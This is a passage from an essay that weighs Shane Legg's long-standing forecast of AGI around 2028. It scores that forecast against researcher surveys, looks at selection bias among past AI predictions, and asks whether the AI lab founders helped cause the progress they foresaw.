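Legg's blog forecast scores 1.3 points better than the researchers' forecast if AGI arrives in 2028 and 2.4 points worse if it arrives in 2045. If those were the only two possible years, the probability of 2028 would have to be above about 65% for Legg's forecast to have the better expected score. His interview answers would have been the safer choice, since they also beat the researchers' forecast in 2028 and lose by much less in 2045.

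The result for 2028 may look small for a forecast that most experts thought far too early. It is not larger because the researchers gave AGI about a 24% chance of arriving before 2029, which improves their score. The 2016 survey that Musk disputed had a median date of around 2060 and would score worse than the earlier surveys if AGI arrives in 2028.

This rule can't score Kurzweil's forecast, because he named a year, 2029, without saying how sure he was. If we treated that date as certain, any other year would result in an infinite penalty. He was also predicting something different, a machine that passes the Turing test. Language models can already fool many people in short conversations, so by a generous standard his date was a few years too late. A stricter judge would wait for longer and more searching tests.

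The researchers' target also differed from Legg's. In the main survey, they were asked about machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Minimal AGI in 2028 would meet Legg's current definition but perhaps not the survey's.

### Whether he was picked because he looks right

People have been predicting human-level AI for as long as there have been computers. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good thought that an "ultraintelligent machine" would probably exist before the end of the century. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton suggested that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training new radiologists, but hospitals still employ them.

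With enough predictions, somebody's will look good. Suppose 20 people each pick a year at random from the 40 years between 2010 and 2049. The chance that at least one of them lands within a year of the right answer, if it is somewhere in the middle, is:

1 − (37/40)^20 = 79%

That person would later seem to have had unusual insight. Legg also became much better known when he co-founded DeepMind. If DeepMind had failed in 2012, few people would now quote the same forecast from a postdoctoral researcher's blog.

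This explanation has limits. Legg put his forecast in writing with probabilities attached, gave reasons, and repeated it for 17 years while most of his colleagues thought it absurd. TIME and Patel were asking him about the forecast in 2023, so nobody had to search through old blogs in 2026 to find him. He also made several other predictions that we can check, and their results are mixed, as one would expect from someone well informed rather than lucky. He did well on supercomputers until 2020 and on the kind of model that machine learning would produce, was late on proto-AGI, and was wrong about neuroscience.

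The other founders have a weaker record on dates. Musk's deadline for "something seriously dangerous" was 2024 at the latest, and Sutskever's best case for AGI ended in 2025. Neither was a central estimate, so neither miss is strong evidence by itself. But counting only Legg's forecasts would make the founders' record look better than it is.

Minimal AGI hasn't arrived yet, and at the end of 2026 Legg's forecast looks right mainly because other people's forecasts have moved towards it. Some of those people run AI companies, and predicting an early date helps them attract money and staff, as it helped Brockman in 2018. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from people who don't benefit from an early date.

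### Building what they predicted

Legg and the founders of OpenAI contributed to the trend by starting the laboratories, recruiting people who shared their expectations and raising the money for the computers. If a person predicts that a bridge will open in 2028 and then pays for it, the opening is stronger evidence that they had money and good engineers than that they were skilled at reading trends.

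This affects the hardware argument most, because the forecasts may have helped to cause the growth that now counts in their favour. Higher spending accounts for most of the recent growth in training compute, and investors provided the money largely because the founders told them what it would buy. Someone who extended the 2009 curves without sharing the founders' belief would have expected much smaller training runs.

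Legg's older argument can accommodate part of this objection. He expected growing data and computing power to draw more people into the search for better algorithms, and DeepMind and OpenAI fit that expectation. The language models that now look most like AGI also weren't part of DeepMind's original plan, and came largely from OpenAI. To make his forecast come true, Legg would have had to influence his rivals as well as his own laboratory, and he probably influenced his rivals only indirectly.

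Who makes an event happen doesn't affect a forecast's accuracy, but it matters a great deal for judging the method behind the forecast. If AGI arrives in 2028, we won't be able to tell how much of the forecast's success came from extrapolating computing power and how much came from a few people believing the extrapolation and acting on it.

The same people can also delay human-level AI. 80,000 Hours expects funding and the number of AI researchers to stop growing at their present rate by around 2030. It expects progress to slow then unless AI is good enough to speed up its own development. Several laboratory leaders have called for a deliberate slowdown before that, and Legg told the Financial Times in September that the idea was "worth considering". His 2011 forecast made an exception only for disasters such as nuclear war. If the laboratories agree to wait and minimal AGI arrives in 2032,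 his forecast will have been wrong partly because of a delay he helped cause.
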